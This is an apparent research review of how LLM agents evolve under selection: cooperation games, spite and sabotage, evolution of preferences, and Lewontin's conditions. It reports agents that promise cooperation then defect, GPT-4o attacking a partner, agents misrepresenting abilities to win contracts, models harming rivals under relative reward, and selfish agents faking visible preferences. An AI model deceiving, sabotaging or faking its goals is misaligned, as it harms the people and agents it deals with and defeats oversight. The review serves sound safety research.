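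After each game, the richer half of the agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This continued for ten generations. Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with the highest scores, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o. Claude's strategies for withholding help from free riders grew more intricate, while GPT-4o's strategies became more distrustful. When donors could also spend resources to punish others, only the Claude populations benefited. Results also varied between runs of the same model, depending partly on the strategies the first generation wrote.

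Each population ran only one model, so selection acted on strategies rather than models. The model's tendencies determined which new strategies appeared. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether Claude agents would spread in a population that also contained GPT-4o.

### Programs that read each other and agents that talk

An agent might avoid the problem of trust by examining its partner's strategy in advance. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had language models write programs that could read their opponents' code. The replicator equation, applied to the resulting payoffs, gave different results for two games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mix.

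The second game was the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains one point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. Agents told only to maximize their own payoff took over from every starting mix. The researchers suggest that reciprocity is simple to program in the prisoner's dilemma but much harder in a game that also involves movement.

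Messages can also help agents cooperate, if they mean what they write. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) gave neutral, benevolent or deceptive instructions to one small model, Gemma 3 12B. Pairs of agents played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a 10% chance that each move would be reversed. In one game without messages, two neutral agents began taking turns defecting after a defection, as two tit-for-tat agents would, and eventually both defected until the end. With messages, an agent could explain a defection and announce a return to cooperation.

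Deceptive agents mostly promised to cooperate and then defected. Their partners stopped cooperating with them. When messages were allowed, deceivers died out under the replicator equation, and the benevolent type was stable in 70% of the resampled payoff tables. However, benevolent agents intended to cooperate in only 33% of rounds, so the label overstates how cooperative they were.

Messages had the opposite effect in a four-player game where agents could harvest apples or do the cleaning that kept the apples growing. In a group with three benevolent agents, a deceiver earned 3.76 points per round without messages and 7.13 with them, while the others' earnings fell from 2.14 to 1.38. The deceiver often promised to clean and then harvested. The others could not exclude it from the benefits of their cleaning, so refusing to clean would have hurt everyone.

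### Why the results conflict

The results conflict most sharply for GPT-5.4 Mini. When it wrote strategies for pairs, its aggressive ones almost never took over from an even start. But its selfish strategies came to dominate in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which simulated 512 users of three models. Each user told a model to favour either the group or the user's own interests, and users tended to copy others who earned more.

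In groups of 64, selfish strategies written by GPT-5.4 Mini made up 65% of the population in a public goods game and 80% in a game about preventing a disaster. Across all three models, the results depended heavily on the size of the groups in which agents played:

| Game | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
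| **Public goods** | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| **Preventing a disaster** | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| **Shared resource** | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Welfare is the total payoff on a scale from the lowest possible (0%) to the highest (100%). Cooperation is harder in the larger groups for two reasons that don't apply to a reciprocator in a pair. First, an agent in the public goods game gives up 1 point to contribute, and the group divides 2 points equally, so the contributor gets back 0.50 points in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Second, agents see only how many others cooperated, so they cannot punish a defector without also punishing cooperators.

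Small groups also differ more from one another. If half the population is group-minded, one in 16 groups of four will contain only group-minded agents, and these agents can earn enough to be copied. Nearly all groups of 64 have a similar mix, so selfish agents have an advantage in almost all of them.

A larger population can have the opposite effect from a larger group. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five models play a game in which six agents each start with 40 units and contribute to a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120 units, the agents may lose everything they kept. All six share the same pool and risk, so whoever contributes least always earns the most in the group.

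When the population was a single group, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which usually skipped its last payment and made its group miss the target. With a 90% risk of loss, groups formed by selection reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of models chosen at random. In populations of at least seven or eight agents, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always paid exactly its fair share. An agent in a larger population also competes with agents in other groups, so making its own group fail puts it at a disadvantage. Huynh and colleagues also cite a June 2026 experiment by Celiktemel and colleagues in which prompts evolved towards defection when selection acted on individuals, but stayed cooperative when it acted on groups.

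Group size can affect a group's behavior even without selection. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) varied the number of models in a simple coordination game and found that this changed what the group settled on.

It is less clear whether newer models lead to worse outcomes. In February 2026, the first version of the study of 512 users reported that they tended to do so, compared with older models, when agents put their own gain first. The revised version, the source of the figures above, omits this comparison. When agents played in pairs, aggressive takeovers did not generally become more common with newer models. Both findings could be true if newer models are better at following an instruction to be selfish, since selfishness benefits an agent in a large group but meets retaliation in a pair.

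Rankings of companies are also unstable. GPT-4o did worst in the donor game, GPT-4o mini went extinct in short matches because it cooperated, and GPT-5.4 Mini was among the most resistant to aggression in long ones. These three OpenAI models played different games, and in the donor game each model competed only with copies of itself. A fair comparison would put the models in one population and vary match length, noise and group size separately.

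## When harming competitors pays

When agents contribute to a shared pool, the one that contributes least ends up with a higher payoff than the others. An agent can also gain an advantage over its rivals by harming them directly, and selection can favour this even when it lowers the agent's own payoff.

### What counts as spite

Spite is behaviour that harms both the actor and another. Most harmful behaviour is selfish rather than spiteful, because the actor gains from it. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed pairs of language-model agents in a simulated world that was running out of energy. GPT-4o attacked its partner in 83% of trials, but in only 17% when the prompt presented the situation as a game. The other five models never attacked. GPT-4o's attacks were selfish, since an attacker could take the energy it needed to survive.

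Punishment differs from spite because the harm is meant to change someone's behaviour. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* (2024) contrasts two animal experiments. Chimpanzees were most likely to cut off a partner's food after the partner had stolen from them. Capuchin monkeys did so whenever the partner had more food than they did, regardless of how the partner had got it, which looks more like spite.

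Harming a competitor can also benefit the actor later, for instance by deterring attackers. Biologists count an act's effects over the actor's whole lifetime, so they call the harmful act selfish if the later gain exceeds the initial loss.

AI safety researchers often use "spite" to mean a motive. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) calls an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. This motive may benefit the agent, and agents that lack it may still harm rivals because their reward depends on beating them.

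### Why small populations reward harm

Suppose the firm has five agents that each earn 20 points, and one of them gives up 2 points to make a random rival lose 10. The saboteur now has 18 points, while the other four average 17.5. If the firm copies agents in proportion to their points, the saboteur's chance of being copied next rises from 20% to 20.5%. The three agents it left alone each have a higher chance, 22.7%.

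In general, an agent that pays c to inflict damage d on one of its N − 1 rivals lowers its own payoff by c and the rivals' average by d/(N − 1). It therefore improves its relative standing when

d/(N − 1) > c

With d = 10, sabotage pays at any cost below 2.5 points among five agents, but only below 0.1 among 101.

The condition stays the same as saboteurs spread. A saboteur doesn't target itself, so it faces one fewer saboteur than a peaceful agent does and expects to lose d/(N − 1) less to sabotage. Selection therefore favours sabotage until all five agents practise it. Each agent then uses 2 points to sabotage another, loses 10 to sabotage and ends up with 8 instead of 20.

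Hamilton described this effect in 1970 as negative relatedness. With two saboteurs among five agents, one in four of a saboteur's possible victims is a saboteur, compared with two in four for a peaceful agent. The difference, −1/4, is a saboteur's relatedness to its possible victims. In a population of N agents, this relatedness is −1/(N − 1). Damage d counts as a benefit of −d, so Hamilton's rule, rb > c, becomes d/(N − 1) > c.

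Whether this is spite depends on how cost is measured. The saboteur loses points but increases its expected number of copies. Biologists who measure cost in surviving offspring therefore classify this kind of indiscriminate harm as selfish. In their view, spite requires an actor that can direct its harm at individuals less related to it than those who benefit from the reduced competition.

Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, defined an ESS as a strategy under which a lone mutant does no better than the residents do on average. A strategy can meet this condition by lowering the mutant's payoff as well as by raising the residents' own. Schaffer called the resulting behaviour "spiteful" and showed that it becomes stronger as the population shrinks.

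Ordinary competition can have the same effect. Suppose five agents spend points on bids for a contract worth 100 points, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. At the Nash equilibrium, each spends 16 and makes an average profit of 4. If one agent raises its spending to 20, its average profit falls to 3.8, but each rival's falls to 3.0. Under Schaffer's definition, the stable level is 20 each, at which the average profit is zero. When entering a contest has a cost, *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* finds that players enter more often and try harder under Schaffer's ESS than at the Nash equilibrium. Their combined spending can exceed the value of the prize.

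### Firms that imitate the most profitable one

Fernando Vega-Redondo proved a related result about markets in 1997. In his model, several firms sell the same product, and the price falls as their total output rises. Each firm copies the output of whichever firm made the most profit, but occasionally a firm tries a different output. In the long run, output settles at the competitive level, where the price equals the cost of producing one more unit.

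Suppose there are four firms, each unit costs 10 to make, and the price is 70 minus total output:

| Output | Profit of the firm that differs | Profit of each other firm |
|---|---|---|
| **All produce 12** | – | 144 |
| **One raises output to 15** | 135 | 108 |
| **All produce 15** | – | 0 |
| **One cuts output to 12** | 36 | 45 |
| **One raises output to 18** | −54 | −45 |

A firm interested only in its own profit would keep producing 12, the Nash equilibrium. If one firm produces 15, it earns less than before but more than its rivals, so they copy it, and soon nobody makes a profit. A firm that then cuts its output to 12 earns 36 instead of nothing. But its rivals earn 45, so nobody copies the cut, and the firm goes back to 15.

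Customers benefit because the price falls from 22 to 10. Selection on relative success can therefore be bad for the competitors and good for everyone else. Whether the public should worry about AI systems that compete this way depends on how they harm their rivals, since price cuts and sabotage can both satisfy the same inequality.

### Harm that helps relatives

In the cases so far, the actor gains on its rivals. E. O. Wilson pointed out in 1975 that harm can also spread if it benefits a third party related to the actor. If the actor loses c and the third party, whose relatedness to the actor is r, gains e, this "Wilsonian" spite spreads when re > c. Unlike "Hamiltonian" spite, it doesn't require negative relatedness, meaning that the actor is less related to the victim than to the population on average.

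Bacteria provide the best-known evidence. Some cells burst and release a toxin that kills other strains, while members of their own strain carry a gene that makes them immune. A cell that bursts leaves no offspring, so it can't benefit from the act itself. Suppose its strain makes up a share p of the local population, and the survivors fill the vacant places in proportion to their numbers. The cell's relatedness to its victims is then −p/(1 − p). If its strain makes up 10% of the population, selection favors bursting only if it kills more than nine rivals, compared with more than one if the strain makes up 50%.

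Andy Gardner and Stuart West call this spite, because the cell harms others that are less related to it than the average competitor. Laurent Lehmann and colleagues argued in 2006 that it could equally be called indirect altruism, because the cell dies and its relatives get the food and space. The two descriptions predict the same behaviour and differ in whether they emphasise the victims or the beneficiaries. The same dispute applies to some parasitic wasps, whose sterile larvae kill less related larvae in the same caterpillar, leaving more food for their siblings.

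The bacterial formula suits AI models better than the one for single agents. If one model runs 40% of the agents in a market, and customers who leave a rival move to other agents in proportion to market share, the model picks up 40% of the work its rivals lose. Its relatedness to them is −2/3, even if the market contains a million instances. Harming rivals can therefore be worthwhile for a dominant lineage when it wouldn't be for any single instance. But the harm produces more copies of the model only if customers respond by moving their work.

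### Where AI systems compete on relative results

Ranking competitors rewards harm only if they can affect one another's scores. A model answering a fixed set of mathematics questions can't lower another model's score, but a model playing in a tournament may be able to. In *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Caspar Oesterheld imagines a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players can occasionally take 100 points from an opponent without losing any of their own or being noticed. A player that wants points has no reason to do this, but a player that wants a high rank always does, and would even give up a few of its own points to do it.

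Oesterheld thinks the incentive to harm competitors was weak in past prisoner's dilemma tournaments, which gave entrants few ways to hurt an opponent without losing much themselves. The incentive also weakens as the number of entrants grows, since a random opponent is less likely to be a close rival. But if only two entrants have a realistic chance of winning and can recognize each other, their match is effectively zero-sum, however many others take part. The few developers of the most advanced models may be in a similar position.

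Contracts that go to a single winner also make success relative. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) cites an experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts as a result. The deception harms honest bidders, but it is selfish because the deceivers gain the work.

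Some developers train language models on two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In *Breaking the Impasse* (2026), a win typically earns +1 and a loss −1. *SPIRAL* (2025) has models play such games against copies of themselves, and reports that the reasoning skills they gain carry over to other tasks. In these games, an agent that wants to win behaves identically to one that wants its opponent to lose, so the score neither favours spite nor removes it.

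A relative reward can make existing models harm a rival. In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) gave two copies of a model separate tasks and based their reward either on their own results or on the difference between them. When the prompt stated what a model would gain by harming its rival, all three models in the main experiment caused harm far more often under the relative reward. Without that information, only Claude Sonnet 4.5's increase was too large to attribute to chance. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never harmed the rival in 100 runs and mostly gave harm and fairness as their reasons, so a model may recognize the advantage and still decline it.

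Harm without such a reward would be better evidence of spite. Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, had eight models choose how to split points with a peer. In one version, the first option gave the chooser 5 points and the peer 7, the second gave the chooser 4 and the peer 2, and the other two were worse for both. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Small 3.2 regularly picked the second, which gave the chooser 1 point less than the first and the peer 5 less. They described it as fair or good for both sides, and Ramamoorthy and colleagues classify Mistral's play as cooperative. The choice may reflect a reluctance to fall behind more than a wish to do harm. Llama 4 Maverick's behaviour in another version is harder to explain that way, because it moved to options that imposed heavy losses on the peer and also left itself worse off. But the researchers made up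 the peer's choices, and the prompt described the game as an evaluation, which may have encouraged the models to compete.

### Could training produce spiteful AI?

Macé and colleagues worry about spite because it makes conflict more attractive. A spiteful agent minds less if a fight destroys resources on both sides, and it enjoys the loser's loss. They suggest four ways in which training could produce it:

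- If developers keep whichever agent scores highest in a shared environment, wanting rivals to fail is a direct route to being kept.
- Opponents may concede more to an agent that they believe would fight at any cost.
- A model trained to imitate people may learn from those who take revenge even when it doesn't benefit them.
- A motive that worked in training may extend too far. If a threat is so severe that nobody ever provokes it, the agent never has to carry it out, so training never corrects its severity.

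Hammond and colleagues also warn that selection on relative performance could favour spite and vengefulness. But they list it as an open question whether agents rewarded this way are more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for absolute performance.

There is more evidence for the fourth route. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes "emergent misalignment", in which models trained on one narrow kind of misbehaviour often become malicious more generally. The center, where Macé and colleagues did their work, has since moved from measuring traits such as spite to studying how they emerge. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* proposes that a model learns traits that go together in its training data as a bundle, so reinforcing one can bring out the others. If this is right, a model could become spiteful even if harming rivals never benefited it.

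The first objection to the selection argument is that harming a competitor gains less in a large market, as the inequality shows. This is convincing for a market with a hundred independent models of similar size, but much less so for one with three dominant lineages. Existing models may not respond to the smaller gain anyway. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), increasing the number of debating models from four to ten didn't significantly change how competitively they behaved, although it would cut the relative gain from harming one rival by two thirds. A fair judge did make them less competitive.

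Retaliation is a bigger obstacle. Among the firm's five agents, sabotage costs 2 points and lowers the rivals' average by 2.5, so the saboteur gains only half a point relative to them. If the victim can strike back at the same cost and with the same effect, a 6% chance of retaliation is enough to make sabotage a losing strategy. The threat of retaliation protects agents only if they can identify who harmed them and survive to respond.

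Developers can also penalize harm, or stop rewarding it. Macé and colleagues recommend replacing zero-sum games with other tasks that teach the same skills, removing vengeful examples from training data, and selecting models for their absolute performance. Selecting for absolute performance can still reward sabotage if the firm keeps the ten agents with the most points, because an agent can benefit from pushing a rival out of the top ten. Oesterheld proposes dividing the competitors into two groups, letting each agent play only against the other group, and ranking it only within its own. Harming an opponent then can't improve an agent's rank. But each agent meets only about half as many opponents, which makes the ranking less reliable.

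Penalties are harder to design, because people may want AI systems to punish cheats, and a developer would have to tell useful punishment from spite. Making an AI system less spiteful could also lead its opponents to offer it worse deals. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, partly because opponents often won't know how spiteful a system is. But this lack of knowledge also weakens their second route, since spite can't win concessions from opponents who don't know about it. In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton therefore assume that agents know one another's preferences, which they acknowledge is a substantial assumption.

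## Evolution of preferences

In most of the models so far, a type is a fixed strategy, such as reciprocating. An AI agent that understands its situation instead has goals and works out what to do in each case. Economists model such agents with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992. Each agent has preferences and chooses the action that best satisfies them. Selection acts on the resulting material payoffs, such as profits, not on how satisfied the agents are. A type in these models is a preference, and the question is which ones spread.

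Agents that care about more than their own material payoff can outcompete agents that care only about it, even though material payoff determines which agents get copied. This can happen because other agents respond to what an agent wants, and their response can be worth more than the payoff the agent gives up.

### A preference that makes a rival back down

Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 12 − q₁ − q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are their outputs, and production costs nothing. Each firm knows what the other wants. A selfish firm maximizes its own profit, while a spiteful one first subtracts s times its rival's profit. The best output for firm 1 is then

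q₁ = [12 − (1 − s₁)q₂]/2

Two selfish firms (s = 0) produce 4 each and earn 16 each. A spiteful firm (s = 1) produces 6 whatever its rival does. A selfish rival's best response is to cut its output to 3, so the spiteful firm earns 18 and the selfish one 9. But two spiteful firms both produce 6, which drives the price to zero.

| Profit of the row firm | Against s = 0 | Against s = 1/3 | Against s = 1 |
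|---|---|---|---|
| **s = 0** | 16 | 12.96 | 9 |
| **s = 1/3** | 17.28 | 13.5 | 8 |
| **s = 1** | 18 | 12 | 0 |

The stable value is s = 1/3. If a firm produces q, a rival with this preference produces 6 − q/3, so the firm earns a profit of q(6 − 2q/3). That profit is highest at q = 4.5, which is what a firm with s = 1/3 produces, so no firm with a different s can do better. When every firm has this preference, each earns 13.5 instead of 16, and customers pay 3 instead of 4.

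Unlike the saboteur among five agents, the spiteful firm raises its own profit, so its preference can spread even among a million firms that meet in pairs. The preference works as a commitment because the rival knows that the spiteful firm won't back down, and so backs down itself.

### When a visible preference for helping wins

The same logic can favour altruism. Suppose two agents work on a joint project and each earns x(12 + y/2 − x), where x is its own effort and y is its partner's. Each agent's effort raises the other's return on effort. Two selfish agents each put in 8 and earn 64. An agent that also gives weight 1/3 to its partner's payoff puts in 8.7, and a selfish partner responds by raising its own effort to 8.2. The altruist earns 64.3 and its partner 66.9.

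An altruist paired with a selfish agent earns less than its partner but more than selfish agents earn with one another, which is enough for altruism to spread in a large population. When altruists are common, they earn 67.5 with one another, while a rare selfish agent among them earns 66.9.

Both examples have payoffs of the form x(m + ky − x). *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2022) gives the stable weight on the other's payoff as k/(2 − k). This weight is −1/3 in the duopoly, where k is −1, and 1/3 in the joint project, where k is 1/2. Actions are strategic substitutes if more of one reduces the gain from the other, and strategic complements if it increases that gain. *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?* (Bester and Güth, 1994) found that whether selection favours altruism depends on this difference, and later work extended the result to spite and to a wide class of games.

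If AI agents could see one another's preferences, selection would tend to make them altruistic where they work in teams but spiteful where they compete for the same customers, so transparency alone would not be a safeguard.

### When preferences are hidden

Suppose the firms can no longer see each other's s. In a population where everyone has s = 1/3 and produces 4.5, a selfish newcomer produces 3.75. Its rivals don't notice and keep producing 4.5, so it earns 14.06, more than the 13.5 they earn against each other. If they had seen that it was selfish, they would have raised their output to 4.8, and the newcomer would have earned 12.96. Hiding the preference therefore reverses the direction of selection. Similarly, a firm with s = 1 among selfish firms earns 18 if they can see its preference and 12 if they can't.

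In 2001, Ok and Vega-Redondo, and separately Ely and Yilankaya, showed in a general setting that if agents meet at random and preferences are hidden, selection leads back to behaviour that maximizes one's own material payoff. Ok and Vega-Redondo's result requires a large population, because in a small one a single newcomer can change what everyone else does.

Full visibility does not guarantee the spiteful outcome either. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) allowed every possible preference and found that a stable population must then be efficient, meaning its members could not all do better by acting differently. In the duopoly, a mutant could produce 4.5 against firms with s = 1/3 and 3 against its own kind. It would earn the usual 13.5 against those firms and 18 against its own kind, so it would spread. Game theorists call this a "secret handshake".

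DiGiovanni and colleagues object that such a mutant needs a more complicated rule than its rivals, and that complexity reduces fitness. They also point out that preferences compete with plain habits, such as always producing 4.5. A firm with that habit does as well against firms with s = 1/3 as they do against one another. In a single game, if weighing up the rival's preferences reduces fitness at all, selection favours a habit, and every firm ends up producing 4. But an agent that faces many different games would need a separate habit for each. When DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated this with a large enough penalty on game-specific rules, selection again favoured altruistic or spiteful preferences. General-purpose AI agents seem closer to the case with many games.

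In practice, agents will have partial information about one another. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that even a rare signal can destabilize a strict Nash equilibrium if it fully reveals the other agent's preferences. By contrast, *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) shows that an almost uninformative signal leaves every strict Nash equilibrium stable, however often agents receive it. Occasional thorough inspections of AI agents could therefore affect selection more than a vague label on every agent.

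### Partly Kantian preferences

Selfishness wins among hidden preferences only if agents meet at random. Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull worked out in 2013 what happens under assortment. If a rare type meets its own kind with probability r, the stable preference is

u(x, y) = (1 − κ)w(x, y) + κw(x, x), with κ = r

where w(x, y) is the material payoff from doing x when the partner does y. The second term is what the agent would earn if its partner did the same as it does. Alger and Weibull called an agent with this preference *Homo moralis*, because it partly follows Immanuel Kant's principle of acting only as one could want everyone to act. They called κ its degree of morality.

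The preference is stable because a rare mutant can't earn more by acting differently. If the residents do x and the mutant does z, the mutant earns w(z, x) when it meets a resident and w(z, z) when it meets another mutant, which happens with probability r. Its average payoff is therefore (1 − r)w(z, x) + rw(z, z), and *Homo moralis* already chooses the action that maximizes this expression. In the donation game, *Homo moralis* cooperates exactly when κb > c, which is Hamilton's rule if κ = r.

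*Homo moralis* can act differently from an altruist. Suppose an agent can work alone for 1 point or start a joint project, which gives 3 points if its partner joins and 0 if not. If everyone works alone, an altruist has no reason to start a project, since it would lose a point without helping its partner. A population of altruists can therefore get stuck working alone. If r = 1/2, a rare type that always starts projects would earn 1.5 points on average in that population and spread. *Homo moralis* with κ = 1/2 would also start a project there, because it values doing so at half of 0 plus half of 3, or 1.5, compared with 1 for working alone.

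Alger reports that when preferences are also visible, the stable weight on the partner's payoff is above r if actions are strategic complements and below r if they are strategic substitutes.

### Can others see what an AI agent wants?

Language models seem to have preferences that could play this role. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had 20 models from ten providers choose between tasks and then carry out the ones they chose. The models had similar preferences, such as for explaining concepts and troubleshooting, and training objectives do not easily explain many of these preferences.

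Developers can also train preferences into agents. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) used solutions to simple games to fine-tune one version of GPT-4o, now an old model, to maximize its own payoff and another to act as *Homo moralis*. In a repeated duopoly with a prompt that stressed competition, the selfish version charged the Nash equilibrium price and the moral one charged well below it. When the prompt hinted at collusion, both charged more than the Nash price, but the moral version charged less than the selfish one. The original GPT-4o charged close to the monopoly price.

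The moral version's low prices are surprising because the *Homo moralis* formula predicts high prices if only the firms' profits count. A fully Kantian firm in the duopoly above would produce 3, as a cartel would, and the price would be 6. The fine-tuned model may have learned a broader idea of morality that includes customers' interests. The experiment shows that developers can design preferences, but it doesn't show which preferences would spread.

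A preference works as a commitment only if other parties recognize it. An AI agent offers them more to inspect than a human negotiator does, since its owner could publish its weights, prompt or records. But nobody can yet reliably read a model's goals from its weights, though a counterparty with the weights can test the model in trial negotiations. The owner can also publish one prompt and use another. Records are harder to fake if a third party keeps them, but they may come from an earlier version of the agent.

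Asking an agent about its preferences is even less reliable. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) found that GPT and Gemini models often stated preferences that differed from the ones their choices revealed. Small details changed their choices. For instance, one model switched from favouring looks to favouring money when the person looking for a partner was a woman instead of a man.

### Faking a preference

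A selfish agent can gain by faking a visible preference. In the duopoly, suppose a selfish firm convinces its rival that it has s = 1. The rival cuts its output to 3, and the impostor produces 4.5 and earns 20.25, more than the 18 that a truly spiteful firm would earn. If impostors become common, rivals stop believing the signal and go back to producing 4, and truly spiteful firms then earn only 12. Robert Frank argued in 1987 that a conscience can serve as a commitment, and he recognized that selfish people might imitate the signs of one. Robson and Samuelson argued in 2011 that successful signals attract mimics until the signals stop being informative, which may lead to an endless cycle of new signals and mimics.

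Small deceptions by AI agents may be the hardest to stop. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which AI-controlled machines produce both consumer goods and more machines. If buyers can see exactly how a machine divides its output, they pay less for one that makes too many machines, and that type dies out. If they see only a noisy signal, a machine that deviates very slightly can spread, because as the deviation gets smaller, its copying advantage shrinks roughly in proportion while the price penalty shrinks much faster. However small the noise, the only stable outcome is that machines make only more machines and people have nothing to consume. The model doesn't show how long this would take. It also includes no defence other than prices, so regulators or owners who shut down such machines could change the result.

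A constraint that an agent cannot remove is harder to fake than a stated preference. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, study people who choose between an AI agent that can only cooperate and one that can also defect. Anyone who picks the constrained agent to look trustworthy has to cooperate. The choice is a credible signal only if the other side can verify the constraint, which current standards don't make possible. Under the Agent2Agent protocol, for example, an agent must publish a card with its provider, version and capabilities, but the card doesn't certify how the agent will behave.

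In Ao and Wu's model, the evolving population consists of human users. Some are selfish, while others are conditional cooperators, who get extra satisfaction from mutual cooperation but defect if they expect to be exploited. Users meet at random, play a prisoner's dilemma once and can't see each other's preferences. In their example, the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 and the extra satisfaction is worth 3 points, so conditional cooperators cooperate only if they expect at least half of their partners to do so. If conditional cooperators make up 40% of the population, everyone defects and earns 1 point.

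Once the constrained agent is available and visible, 70% of the conditional cooperators adopt it. The rest use the unconstrained agent but cooperate with anyone who has the constrained one. Conditional cooperators now earn 1.31 points on average, while selfish users, who exploit the constrained agents, earn 2.12. Everyone is better off than before, but the selfish type spreads. When conditional cooperators fall to a sixth of the population, nobody uses the constrained agent any more, and selection stops.

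If users could see the other side's agent only half the time, the decline would stop earlier, with a third of the population still conditional cooperators. Seeing the constraint less often makes it less useful, so people give it up sooner. If the constraint failed 10% of the time, the decline would continue further, to 15.5%, because users would sometimes get the chance to defect and so would keep the agent for longer.

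The most useful variation lets people refuse a partner after seeing which agent that partner uses. In one equilibrium, everyone, including selfish users, adopts the constrained agent and refuses to deal with anyone who hasn't. Everyone then earns 3 points, and selection no longer favours selfish users. But selfish users do better in some other equilibria, so the right to refuse helps only if enough people use it this way.

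The predicted decline of cooperative people is less convincing than the account of who exploits whom. The prediction assumes that people's characters change according to what they earn in single encounters with strangers, but people probably replace their software much faster than their characters change in this way. The same calculation could still apply to AI models that firms copy according to their earnings. A model that visibly cannot defect would get some partners to cooperate, but firms would still copy it less than the models that exploit it unless it could refuse to deal with them.

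## Whether AI models meet the conditions for Darwinian evolution

Every calculation so far assumes that agents pass their type on to copies and that some types leave more copies than others. The imaginary firm meets both assumptions by design, but real AI systems might not. The usual test comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin, who in 1970 gave three conditions for evolution by natural selection:

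- Individuals in a population differ in form or behaviour (variation).
- Different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness).
- Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations (heredity).

### Three AI populations

Families of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, meet the conditions most clearly. Among the models on Hugging Face that Laufer and colleagues studied, 15% of derived models had a different licence from their parent and 23% had a different main task. Some models have far more offspring than others, and related models resemble each other more than random pairs do.

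Heredity is looser in AI models than in animals, however. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent resemble each other, on average, more than they resemble the parent, which suggests that developers tend to change their models in the same direction. Laufer and colleagues compared the models' descriptions rather than their weights, so part of this similarity may come from software that fills in the descriptions automatically.

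Lewontin's third condition also requires offspring to resemble their parents in how many offspring they produce. Most direct offspring of IBM's Granite 3.1 were compressed versions that are cheaper to run, and none of those had offspring of its own. A model can therefore inherit most of its parent's abilities and still have no offspring.

Whether a closed commercial model, whose weights stay with the developer, meets the conditions depends on which population is considered. Instances of the same weights don't meet them because they don't vary. Candidate versions inside the company can meet them, since they vary, the company releases some and drops others, and their successors reuse data and methods. But if a company replaces its old model with a single new one, no selection has occurred, because no variant left more descendants than another.

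This may explain why *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) finds that modern AI systems naturally lack heritable variation, while Hendrycks finds plenty. The 2026 paper considers single trained models, which can't produce variants by themselves, and Hendrycks considers all the models that different organizations build and adapt.

Running agents meet the conditions for Darwinian evolution only if they differ from one another in lasting ways. A population meets all three conditions if each agent rewrites its own prompt or builds up its own memory, and someone starts new agents from the files of the most successful ones.

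Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking AI deployments for such a loop. An auditor would ask whether agents can start new instances by themselves, whether their prompts, memories or code persist, what makes these vary, what determines which versions survive, and what outside systems the agents can reach. They cite an agent that revises its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run, which is learning on its own but becomes selection if several versions exist and some leave more copies than others.

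### Why the test is easy to pass

Hendrycks illustrates the conditions with web browsers. Early browsers differed, users chose among them, and developers copied features from the successful ones. Chrome spread, and Microsoft released the last version of Internet Explorer in 2022. Browsers therefore meet all three conditions, but they haven't become selfish or hard to control. Dog breeds also meet the conditions, because Lewontin didn't require variation to be random or selection to be blind. Hendrycks's heredity condition is weaker still. It requires only that later systems resemble earlier ones, whether through copying, imitation or reused training data.

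The conditions also don't determine where a population is heading. Biologists calculate this with the Price equation, which gives the change in the average of any trait z from one generation to the next:

change in z̄ = Cov(f/f̄, z) + average change from parent to offspring

Here f is an individual's number of offspring, and the last average counts each parent once per offspring. The covariance measures selection, and the other term measures how the trait changes as parents pass it on.

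Suppose half the models in a population flatter users in 20% of their answers and have one derivative each, while the other half flatter users in 40% and have three each. Selection alone would raise the average from 30% to 35%. But if developers train every derivative to flatter 10 percentage points less than its parent, the average falls to 25%, even though selection favours flattery.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* models AI systems whose successors may have little in common with them. Selection therefore need not raise average fitness, which can even fall towards zero. But if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of copies of itself, fitness rises to the highest level that any design can reach.

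### Marginal and paradigmatic cases

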